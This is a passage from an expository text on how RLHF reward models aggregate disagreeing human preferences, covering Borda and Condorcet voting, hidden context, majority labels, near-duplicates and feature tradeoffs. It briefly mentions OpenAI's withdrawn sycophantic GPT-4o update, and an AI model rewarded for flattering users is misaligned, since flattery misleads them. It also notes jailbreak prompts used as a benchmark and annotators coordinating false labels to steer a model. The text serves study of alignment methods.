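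The filter uses a different measure of inconsistency from the one above. It groups prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculates the variance of an annotator's ratings within each theme. It then divides that variance by the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from the annotator's ratings. If an annotator's privacy ratings have a variance of 450 and the random sets have an average variance of 900, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

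The more consistent half of annotators, split at the median ratio, gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% also seems to combine the results of two filters. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels included only consistent annotators, and on 11 when they included only inconsistent ones, for a total of 28 (18.7%). Any smaller pool would change some verdicts by chance, especially on borderline prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many would change with a random half of the annotators.

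A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues chose prompts within each theme that range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who judges by topic, giving about 85 to everything about privacy and about 20 to everything about money, gets a low ratio. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's home address gets a high ratio, even though a reward model should learn that kind of distinction. The ratio also varied more between themes than between annotators, so it depends heavily on the theme.

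The filter therefore probably removes people's views along with some noise. Annotators with high ratios tended to be more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Alternatively, people who look closely at each request may find more of them innocent than people who react to the topic. A developer that used the filter would make its assistant more cautious, and might think it had only improved its data.

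Demographic and psychological traits did not predict the ratio, so the filter might not exclude any particular social group even if it excluded a point of view. But Li and colleagues found that the ratings themselves varied with such traits. People with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated and more liberal people rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when interactions between them were included. Much of the remaining variation could be noise, but the link to traits is a reason not to treat every unusual rating as a mistake.

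Repeating exactly the same item would be a cleaner test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that future datasets repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since an annotator who makes the same choice 75% of the time could easily score 65% or 85%. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting on such measures produces a better reward model.

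### When more than one answer is acceptable

The format of the question can also distort a judgement. An annotator who thinks both replies about the medicine are fine may still have to pick one, and the other is then recorded in the training data as the rejected reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can accept several answers. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts. For each prompt, three people marked the same three responses as acceptable or not and gave their reasons.

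On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three people. A training target that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the others. Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If they had accepted responses at that rate by chance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% therefore shows that people will often accept several answers, but it is not by itself evidence that those answers reflect different cultural perspectives. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, participants accepted one response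 because it explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private business.

Chua and colleagues describe their study as a diagnostic, not a survey of Malaysia. The sample is small, and the prompts were based on online arguments about subjects such as religion, language and government, so the 79% figure may not hold for ordinary requests.

They also didn't train a reward model, and a reward model can keep more than one winner, since two responses that people like equally can get equal scores. Comparisons don't show whether the responses are any good, because two equally excellent replies and two equally terrible ones both produce a gap of zero. The policy settles on a single winner only later, if the developer trains it with a very low penalty λ.

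People who accept both responses may still prefer one. Nobody in the study had to choose between responses, so it cannot show how many participants had a preference that a forced choice would have revealed and how many would have had to make one up. Developers could learn more by letting annotators answer "both are fine" or "neither is", or by using sliders like PRISM's, which also give some indication of how strongly people feel.

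### What more judgements can correct

Many comparisons are clear-cut, such as one between a correct answer and a response that just repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences in such cases, and that an unstable preference can be worth learning. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents by scoring A 1.1 higher than B.

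However, the 75% figure can arise in other ways. An annotator who always picks whichever response appears first will choose A 75% of the time if A appears first 75% of the time. Showing each response first equally often would bring the figure down to 50%, but developers can only correct for influences they have thought of.

Pooling judgements reduces random error but does not eliminate it. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators have a view and 80% of them prefer A to B, while the other 40 click at random. A would get 68 votes on average. With more annotators of the same kind, A's share would approach 68% rather than 80%, so the reward model would score A above B by 0.75 instead of 1.39. It would still rank A first, but it would underestimate how many of the people with a view prefer A.

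Errors in the same direction don't cancel out when scores are averaged. On one PluriHarms pair, about finding security flaws in software, 22% of annotators gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. On the reactor pair, 24% of annotators did so, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, asking ten thousand people instead of a hundred would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

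Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a sample of PRISM participants choose one language model for everyone, and found a similar limit. Larger samples were less likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. But samples of 100 American men tended to choose worse models for the US population than samples of 100 people drawn from that population.

When one person's feedback on each output is used directly as the reward, a careless click determines the entire reward for that output, although such errors partly cancel over a long training run. A reward model learns from many judgements, so its score may be closer to an annotator's settled view than a careless judgement by that annotator. Neither method removes a bias that annotators share. If annotators reliably favour flattery, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests some users do, direct feedback rewards flattery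 in the outputs they judge, and a reward model can also reward it in outputs nobody has read.

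## How a reward model settles disagreement

Even if every annotator has a stable preference and reports it accurately, annotators will still disagree, and a reward model that gives each response a single number has to put one response first. The usual fitting procedure has no explicit rule for resolving these disagreements, but it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

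### Fitting scores as a way of voting

A third reply to the person whose dog has died, C, opens with the same sympathy as B, continues with a page about grief and gives the instructions at the end. The sixty people who like brevity rank A first, B second and C third. The forty who find A cold rank B first, C second and A third.

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to both B and C, and all 100 prefer B to C, then A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. But if annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward model gives B the highest score, 0.31 points above A and 1.55 above C.

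To see why, suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same pool. At the best fit, nudging any score up or down brings no improvement, so the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero. Working out that slope for a response y gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

Here z is a response drawn from the pool and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap in score. The left side is the average win rate the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate, or Borda score.

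Let f(t) be the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score t. This function is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

A reply's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies. B's score is 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and 100% prefer it to C. A scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2. The fitted scores reproduce all three averages exactly but get every pair wrong. They imply that 42% of people prefer A to B (the true figure is 60%), 78% prefer A to C (60%) and 82% prefer B to C (100%). If the reference model writes the three replies equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the best policy writes B about 95% of the time.

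No set of Bradley–Terry scores could match all three pairs. If everyone prefers B to C, then B's score must be far above C's. Since A narrowly beats B, A would then have to beat C almost every time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when a single Bradley–Terry model does describe a population's choices, the top-scoring response is also the Condorcet winner. When no such model fits, RLHF can favor a response other than the Condorcet winner, as it does here.

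Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his rule for elections. With three candidates, a first place on a ballot earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The hundred annotators would give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. Halpern and colleagues trace the link between this rule and fitted scores to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later, all assuming that a Bradley–Terry model had produced the results. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the theorem for RLHF, where that assumption usually fails because annotators want different things. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives its own proof.

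The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true win rate for every pair of responses, which would take unlimited data, and that the reward model can score each response independently of the others. In practice, annotators compare each response only a few times, and the reward model has to score similar responses similarly, which can cause errors that no standard voting rule would make. Dai and Fleisig also point out that nothing guarantees which annotators see which responses. The win rate of A over B may therefore come from different people than the win rate of B over C.

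Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda score is only about 0.5, the same as that of an option at 0.4. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average values. This supports the theorem in a very simple setting, but real reward models probably follow the Borda rule more loosely.

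### How the choice of responses acts as a vote

A Borda score is an average over the responses in the pool, so it depends on what the pool contains. Count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. When the opponent is A or B, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's. When the opponent is C, B's win rate is 0.4 higher than A's. If C makes up a share c of the pool, B's overall lead is

0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1

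The reward model ranks B above A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. For example, it ranks A first when C is one response in ten and B first when C is one in three. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and none of them ranks C first.

The mix of sampled responses therefore acts like extra votes on whether A or B should win, though nobody intends it to. A language model usually writes the responses, so the mix depends on that model's habits and on how the developer filters its output. An early model that rambles will produce many replies like C. If a later version seldom rambles, a developer who refits the reward model on its output could see A move into first place and wrongly conclude that annotators' tastes had changed.

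The effect carries over to the trained policy. Halpern and colleagues show that, at the ideal optimum, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that rises with the response's Borda score. This also holds for DPO, because its implicit scores come from the same loss.

Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If 21 of the sixty people who prefer A falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 0.7 to just under 0.6, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behaviour less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the outcome is a set of scores. That seems right for hired annotators, who rarely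 know how the developer will use a given label, but less so for a public feedback button, where an organised group can coordinate its responses.

### The case for the Borda rule

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents overruling a majority as a defect. In its example, five people rank colours, and their preferences follow the same pattern as those for the three replies. The paper calls the Borda outcome counterintuitive.

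But there is a reasonable case for B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while forty people in a hundred rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. If an assistant gives everyone the same kind of reply, it is reasonable to give sixty people their second choice so that the other forty don't get their last. B was also worth more on average under the ratings assumed earlier, but a reward model fitted only to comparisons of A and B did not capture this. Adding C to the pool gave the reward model some indirect evidence of how much the forty disliked A.

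That evidence is unreliable because a low rank does not always mean strong dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for b, and a majority prefers it to both alternatives. The reward model still ranks b first because b has a slightly higher Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a.

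Borda also doesn't always favour compromises. Another of their constructions has two people and three options. In one version, both people rank option a second and disagree about which of the others is best. In the other, one person ranks a first and the other ranks it last. The two people disagree on every pair of options in both versions, so a's Borda score is 0.5 each time. Because the score depends only on average rank, it doesn't distinguish an option that everyone finds tolerable from one that some people love and others hate, and a compromise benefits only when its average rank is high.

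Halpern and colleagues report a different criticism, that when broad, moderate approval is enough to win, bland responses have an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This could plausibly explain some of the sameness in AI systems' writing, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it, because training against the score also narrows what a policy writes.

Borda also has a practical advantage, because it can be calculated from pairwise win rates. Many other voting rules require each person's full ranking of the options, which win rates do not contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for each place on a ballot, Borda is essentially the only one that can be calculated from win rates alone. A developer with pairwise data could also use rules based on majority contests.

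### Hidden context

Differences between annotators are only one reason the same comparison can get different answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day, a lapse of attention or the criterion the annotator had in mind. In each case, the fitted reward model averages over the missing information by the Borda rule.

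In the paper's main illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If most customers are well off, most will prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves richer students' experience but may keep poorer students from finding out how to afford college. The reward model could score the information differently for each group if its input included the student's family income, but it receives only the prompt and the response.

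Hidden context can also be fairly harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. When some responses divide people more than others do, the model's ranking can differ from the ranking by average value.

Their proposed remedy is distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The predicted chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds a random draw from B's:

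P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64% of the time. A close split can therefore mean either that two responses are about equally good or that people disagree about them. Comparisons with further responses help to separate the two, because a divisive response will sometimes beat much better ones and lose to much worse ones. Another version of the method assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

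The researchers tested both versions in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The training data didn't include which criterion produced each label. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

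| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged pessimistically | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, judged by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
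| Ten possible scores, judged pessimistically | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging pessimistically means using the 1st percentile of a response's score distribution. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide distribution, so its pessimistic score is low. The table shows that pessimism caused the improvement, since the distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary reward model did when judged by their mean scores.

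The method could also detect that something was missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the prompt and response could explain. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, the figure was 89% on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the mixture.

However, the conflict in the data was partly artificial. In the original dataset, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary requests with helpfulness labels, so a reward model could guess the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a strong conflict between two known criteria,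 but not how well it finds the subtler conflicts in ordinary data. Nobody trained a policy against these scores, so the experiment also doesn't show how a finished assistant would behave.

Pessimism is also a value judgement, because it gives great weight to whoever likes a response least. That makes sense for instructions that could hurt someone, but it could make things worse in the Pell Grant case. The low-income students' enthusiasm would widen the distribution. In the version that uses a mean and standard deviation, a wider distribution lowers the pessimistic score whether the cause is enthusiasm or dislike, because the method estimates how much people disagree about a response without identifying who disagrees.

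According to Halpern and colleagues, some later approaches keep a single reward model and limit how hard the policy trains against it, some build disagreement into the reward model in other ways, and some train several reward models, each for a different part of the population. Fitting a separate model for every user would take more data than each user provides, so personalisation methods usually adapt a shared model to each user.

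### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can also settle disagreement before fitting the reward model. Several annotators judge the same pair, but the developer records only the majority's choice, so the training data doesn't show the split. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects have done this, treating the minority's votes as noise.

Fitting a reward model to true majority verdicts changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then A ranks first. A stays first however often C appears in the pool, because A is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response head-to-head. When majorities form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and the mix of responses in the pool can again affect which one ranks first.

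Majority labels don't record the size of the majority. A 60–40 preference for A over B and a unanimous preference for B over C are both recorded simply as wins. If all the recorded labels favour A, nothing in the fit keeps the reward gap between A and B small, so the policy will favour A more strongly than a 60–40 split would justify. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that fitting to majority preferences respects the majority's ranking when there is one, although a restricted reward model can then contradict a unanimous preference.

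With small panels, the outcome can depend on the number of annotators. If three random people judge each pair, the majority favours A over B about 65% of the time, and A over C equally often. A's Borda score on the recorded verdicts is 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so the reward model still ranks B first. With five people on each panel, A's score rises to 0.68 and B's falls to 0.66, so A ranks first. A developer who pays for two more labels per pair would probably expect more accurate data, not a change in the voting rule large enough to reverse the result.

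Experiments on hate speech give some idea of what majority labels leave out. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied a dataset in which three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 online posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. When they split between "hateful" and "offensive", they had often highlighted much the same words as their reasons, which suggests that they had read the post properly but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

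Muhumuza and colleagues then trained classifiers on the data. On posts near that line, the classifier trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident in its wrong answers. A classifier trained on the proportions of votes was 65% confident in its errors, and one with a separate output for each annotator was 50% confident. Neither was more accurate than the first on the disputed posts, so keeping the votes mainly lowered the classifiers' confidence. They trained classifiers, not reward models, and present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis. This is plausible because a reward model trained on majority labels also gets no information about which verdicts were close.

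### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways, which can easily change the mix of responses by accident. Suppose a pool contains ten replies about the dog's medicine, with five versions of A, four of B and one of C. C's share is 10%, so A comes first. If the language model then writes two paraphrases of C, C's share rises to 25% and B comes first, even though the paraphrases add no information about what anyone wants.

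Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate cannot change the result, and Borda fails this test. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted the idea to nearly identical responses. They require that adding a near-duplicate barely changes any existing score and that the duplicate's score is close to the original's. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement. Deleting exact copies is easy, but it leaves reworded ones in the data.

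Their solution gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the pool. It treats each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the pool. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with responses at three corners of a square. The two at opposite corners each have a weight of 0.375, and the one between them has 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate next to one of the opposite-corner responses gives that response and its near-duplicate a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two responses fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The standard fit would weight all four responses equally, giving the near-duplicate pair half of the total.

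Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest until the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, after which those about art did. With the weighted fit, each topic's average score barely changed. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators and was designed to show the problem, and the researchers say it does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

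The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. In the Paris experiment, a separate model turned each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how different the descriptions were. The guarantee assumes that people's opinions change only gradually with this distance. If the measure places "flush the pills" close to "never flush the pills" because they share most of their words, the method will treat opposite advice as near-duplicates. Someone must also decide what counts as the whole space. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube with one dimension for each number in the list, and reported similar results for other choices. However, much of such a cube may not correspond to any sensible text.

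Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method requires specifying when two responses are close instead of finding duplicates. In the example, the one-fifth threshold now applies to C's weight instead of its share of the pool, so B wins if the chosen measure assigns more than a fifth of the space to replies like C. Annotators have no more control over that weight than they had over how often the language model wrote such replies.

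## What a single score cannot express

A reward model always ranks responses, even when the annotators as a group have no consistent ranking. It also calculates every score from features that responses share, so correcting one score can make another less accurate. Either problem can remain no matter how many judgements the developer collects.

### When numbers can represent preferences

Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes any preference can be measured and expressed as a quantity. They trace this assumption from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

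Numerical scores can represent one person's preferences over a finite list of responses if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two responses, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

Completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, can fail when someone cannot weigh a gentle reply against a medically precise one. This differs from a tie because a small improvement to one of two tied replies would make it the preferred one, whereas someone who can't compare the replies may remain just as unsure. An annotator who must always pick a winner cannot report being unable to compare them. Lambert and colleagues also mention a minority of economists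 who think preferences are prohibitively difficult to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences.

Numbers that represent a ranking need only be in the right order, so 3, 2 and 1 do as well as 100, 2 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model asks for more, because the gap between two scores also has to match a win rate. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so the win rates must satisfy

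log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

If a reward model gives each response a single score and predicts that people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, it must also predict that they prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time. Suppose people actually prefer A to C 67% of the time, the same as for the other two pairs. The best-fitting scores still rank A, B and C in the order the majorities do, but they predict 61% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C.

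*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test: exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Scores that exist can still be wrong. The paper studies annotators who attend only partly to what they are judging and otherwise fall back on a default. Some defaults pass the test, and the fitted score then reflects the default as well as people's preferences. If the default is strong enough, the score ranks a pair in the opposite order from the one people would choose with full attention.

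### A consistent group of people with inconsistent majorities

The worst failures occur when majority preferences conflict with one another. In the earlier example of three replies about the dog's medicine, A offers no sympathy, B offers two sentences of it, and C offers a page. Suppose the annotators form three equal groups.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers shorter replies | A | B | C |
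| Wants sympathy, preferably brief | B | C | A |
| Thinks sympathy should be thorough or absent | C | A | B |

In a Condorcet cycle, two thirds of people might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A all at once, so any scores must contradict at least one of these majorities.

Each log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69, and they add up to 2.08 around the loop, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires a sum of zero. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. People with no preference among the replies would produce the same scores. Training against these scores leaves the relative probabilities of the three replies as they were in the reference model.

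Every annotator in this example has a complete and transitive ranking, and a separate set of scores for each of the three groups would represent everyone's order of preference. The inconsistency appears only when the developer pools the choices, and asking the same people more carefully would not remove it.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer can check for cycles by looking at responses three at a time, which means 84 sets for nine responses. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is often mentioned in this context, addresses the more complex question of whether any procedure for combining rankings can meet several fairness conditions at once.

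How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. If many people ranked three responses at random, their majorities would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and with many responses, some of them would almost certainly form a cycle. Real preferences have more structure. If everyone had a favourite length and liked replies less the further they were from it, no cycle could form. The example has a cycle only because the third group ranks the middle-length reply last. Such rankings are most likely when responses differ in several ways, which long written answers usually do.

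### Scoring against a unanimous preference

When everyone prefers one response to another, we expect the preferred one to score higher. It does if the reward model can set each response's score independently, because the fit then follows the Borda rule. But a model that only set scores independently could not score a new response. Real reward models calculate the score from a list of numbers, called features, that describe the response.

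In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a new last layer.

Suppose the only features are length and warmth, and each of 300 annotators judges every pair of four new replies. Two hundred always choose the warmer reply, and the other 100 always choose the shorter one.

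| Reply | Words | Warmth (0–100) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 300 | 92 | 0.94 |
| E | 200 | 90 | 0.73 |
| F | 50 | 10 | 0.14 |
| G | 40 | 11 | 0.12 |

G is both warmer and shorter than F, so all 300 annotators prefer it, but F gets the higher score.

The other comparisons cause this. Two thirds of annotators prefer D to E, which is only 2 points less warm, and two thirds also prefer E to F, which is 80 points less warm. If warmth had enough weight to explain the first result, the model would predict that almost everyone prefers E to F. The best fit therefore gives warmth a small weight and uses length to explain the rest of the preference for D, which happens to be 100 words longer than E. Each extra 100 words adds about 0.2 points to the score, although no annotator wants a longer reply. G loses 0.020 points for being ten words shorter and gains only 0.004 for being warmer. More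 judgements would not help, because the data already include every annotator's judgement on every pair.

Ge and colleagues prove that the best-fitting weighted sum of features can contradict a unanimous preference under Bradley–Terry and a very wide range of other convex loss functions. For each such loss, they construct a set of responses and annotators where this happens. Each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, so the model could have represented any one of these rankings. The fit also fails a weaker requirement in this construction, because a majority of annotators share one complete ranking that the model could have reproduced, but the fit produces a different one.

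*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to an effective limit on the size of the reward model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a high loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are frequent or involve very different responses have the most influence on how the fit distributes this limited weight, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence.

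Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible function need not solve this. Unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of its parameters. Two features and three annotators are enough in both cases. The number of responses in their examples grows with the flexibility of the function, from 4 for a polynomial of degree one to 112 for degree ten, and from 27 for a network of width two to 1,683 for width ten. The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists for every fixed size, but it doesn't show how likely a large reward model is to encounter one in ordinary data.

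These constructions also rely on pairs of responses with almost identical features, where ranking the two in the wrong order usually does little harm. In the example above, the gap between F and G is only 0.017 points. The error is more serious if texts with opposite meanings have similar features.

Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, and Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles replace the annotators. If a developer compares responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response can easily be better than another on all three. A reward model fitted to those comparisons could still score it lower.

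Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which responses can differ and the differences are all equally large. Developers could move towards this condition by choosing or reweighting the pairs. This is only a partial remedy, because real text will never meet the condition exactly and the weighted sum can still rank responses differently from the majority.

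Ge and colleagues replace loss minimisation with a rule that considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way. This satisfies both conditions, but it requires knowing the majority and any unanimous preference for every pair. They describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than the usual fit on synthetic and real data. The algorithm also handles incomplete preferences and cycles, but extending it to non-linear reward models and running it efficiently on many responses remain open problems.

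### Finer features expose more disagreement

Features also determine which responses the reward model can tell apart, and therefore which cycles it encounters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies this by splitting a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is how much worse the model predicts choices than someone who knew every true win rate.

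The excess loss is exactly the sum of the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features cannot distinguish. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no set of scores can reproduce, even after averaging over those responses.

The three replies in the cycle illustrate both agreement cost and embedding loss. Suppose the only feature records whether a reply contains more than two sentences of sympathy. A and B then have the same feature value and must share a score. One beats C two thirds of the time and the other one third, so their average win rate against C is 50%. Equal scores for all three replies match that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and all of the error, 0.057 per comparison of two different replies, is embedding loss. Now add a feature that separates A from B. The model can then distinguish all three replies, so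 the embedding loss is zero. The best scores are still equal because the preferences form a cycle, so the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues' main theorem puts a floor under the total:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P

Here e is the average squared error in the win rates caused by confusing responses with one another. P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds a chosen size, with less weight on some lopsided cases. ℓ is the log-odds of a majority of that size. The theorem assumes that the scores don't predict more lopsided splits than the averaged win rates contain. When all three responses are distinguishable and the majorities are two-thirds, the lower bound on the excess loss is about 0.012. The true excess loss is 0.038 when the average includes draws of the same response twice, so the bound is valid but loose.

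Adding features can only reduce e. Dong and colleagues prove that it also raises a lower bound on P, though not necessarily P itself. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the dataset, and that richer features can make a reward model worse.

When new features only add distinctions, the model can ignore them and keep its old scores, so the best achievable excess loss cannot rise. It can fall, or move from one part to the other as it did in the example above. Coarse features make the agreement cost small by hiding disagreement, which a developer who looked only at that term could mistake for consensus.

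Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated preferences and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They used ready-made language models to turn the items into features, then varied how many features they kept. As the number grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The best achievable total cannot rise as features are added, so the increase probably reflects how they obtained the scores, which came from a limited number of fitting steps. For DPO, they took the implicit scores of a fixed policy and averaged them within groups of similar items. The experiments are better evidence of the shift from one kind of error to the other than of a benefit from using fewer features.

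The same split applies to DPO, because its implicit score is still one number per response and the gaps still add up to zero around a loop. Removing the separate reward model does nothing about cycles. (The paper gives the DPO floor as 8e where the general one has 2e, but the inequality behind it supports only 2e.)

Dong and colleagues then asked whether repeated training would find a good balance by itself. In their model, each round refits the features and scores, then makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. Nothing guarantees that either kind of error shrinks, and in a ten-round simulation the total error grew. The process can settle only when every remaining response has the same score. This last result depends on leaving out ordinary RLHF's penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

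### Choosing without a score

If the problem comes from forcing comparisons into a single order, a developer can train on the comparisons directly. The method is based on the maximal lottery, an old idea from voting theory, which picks a response at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

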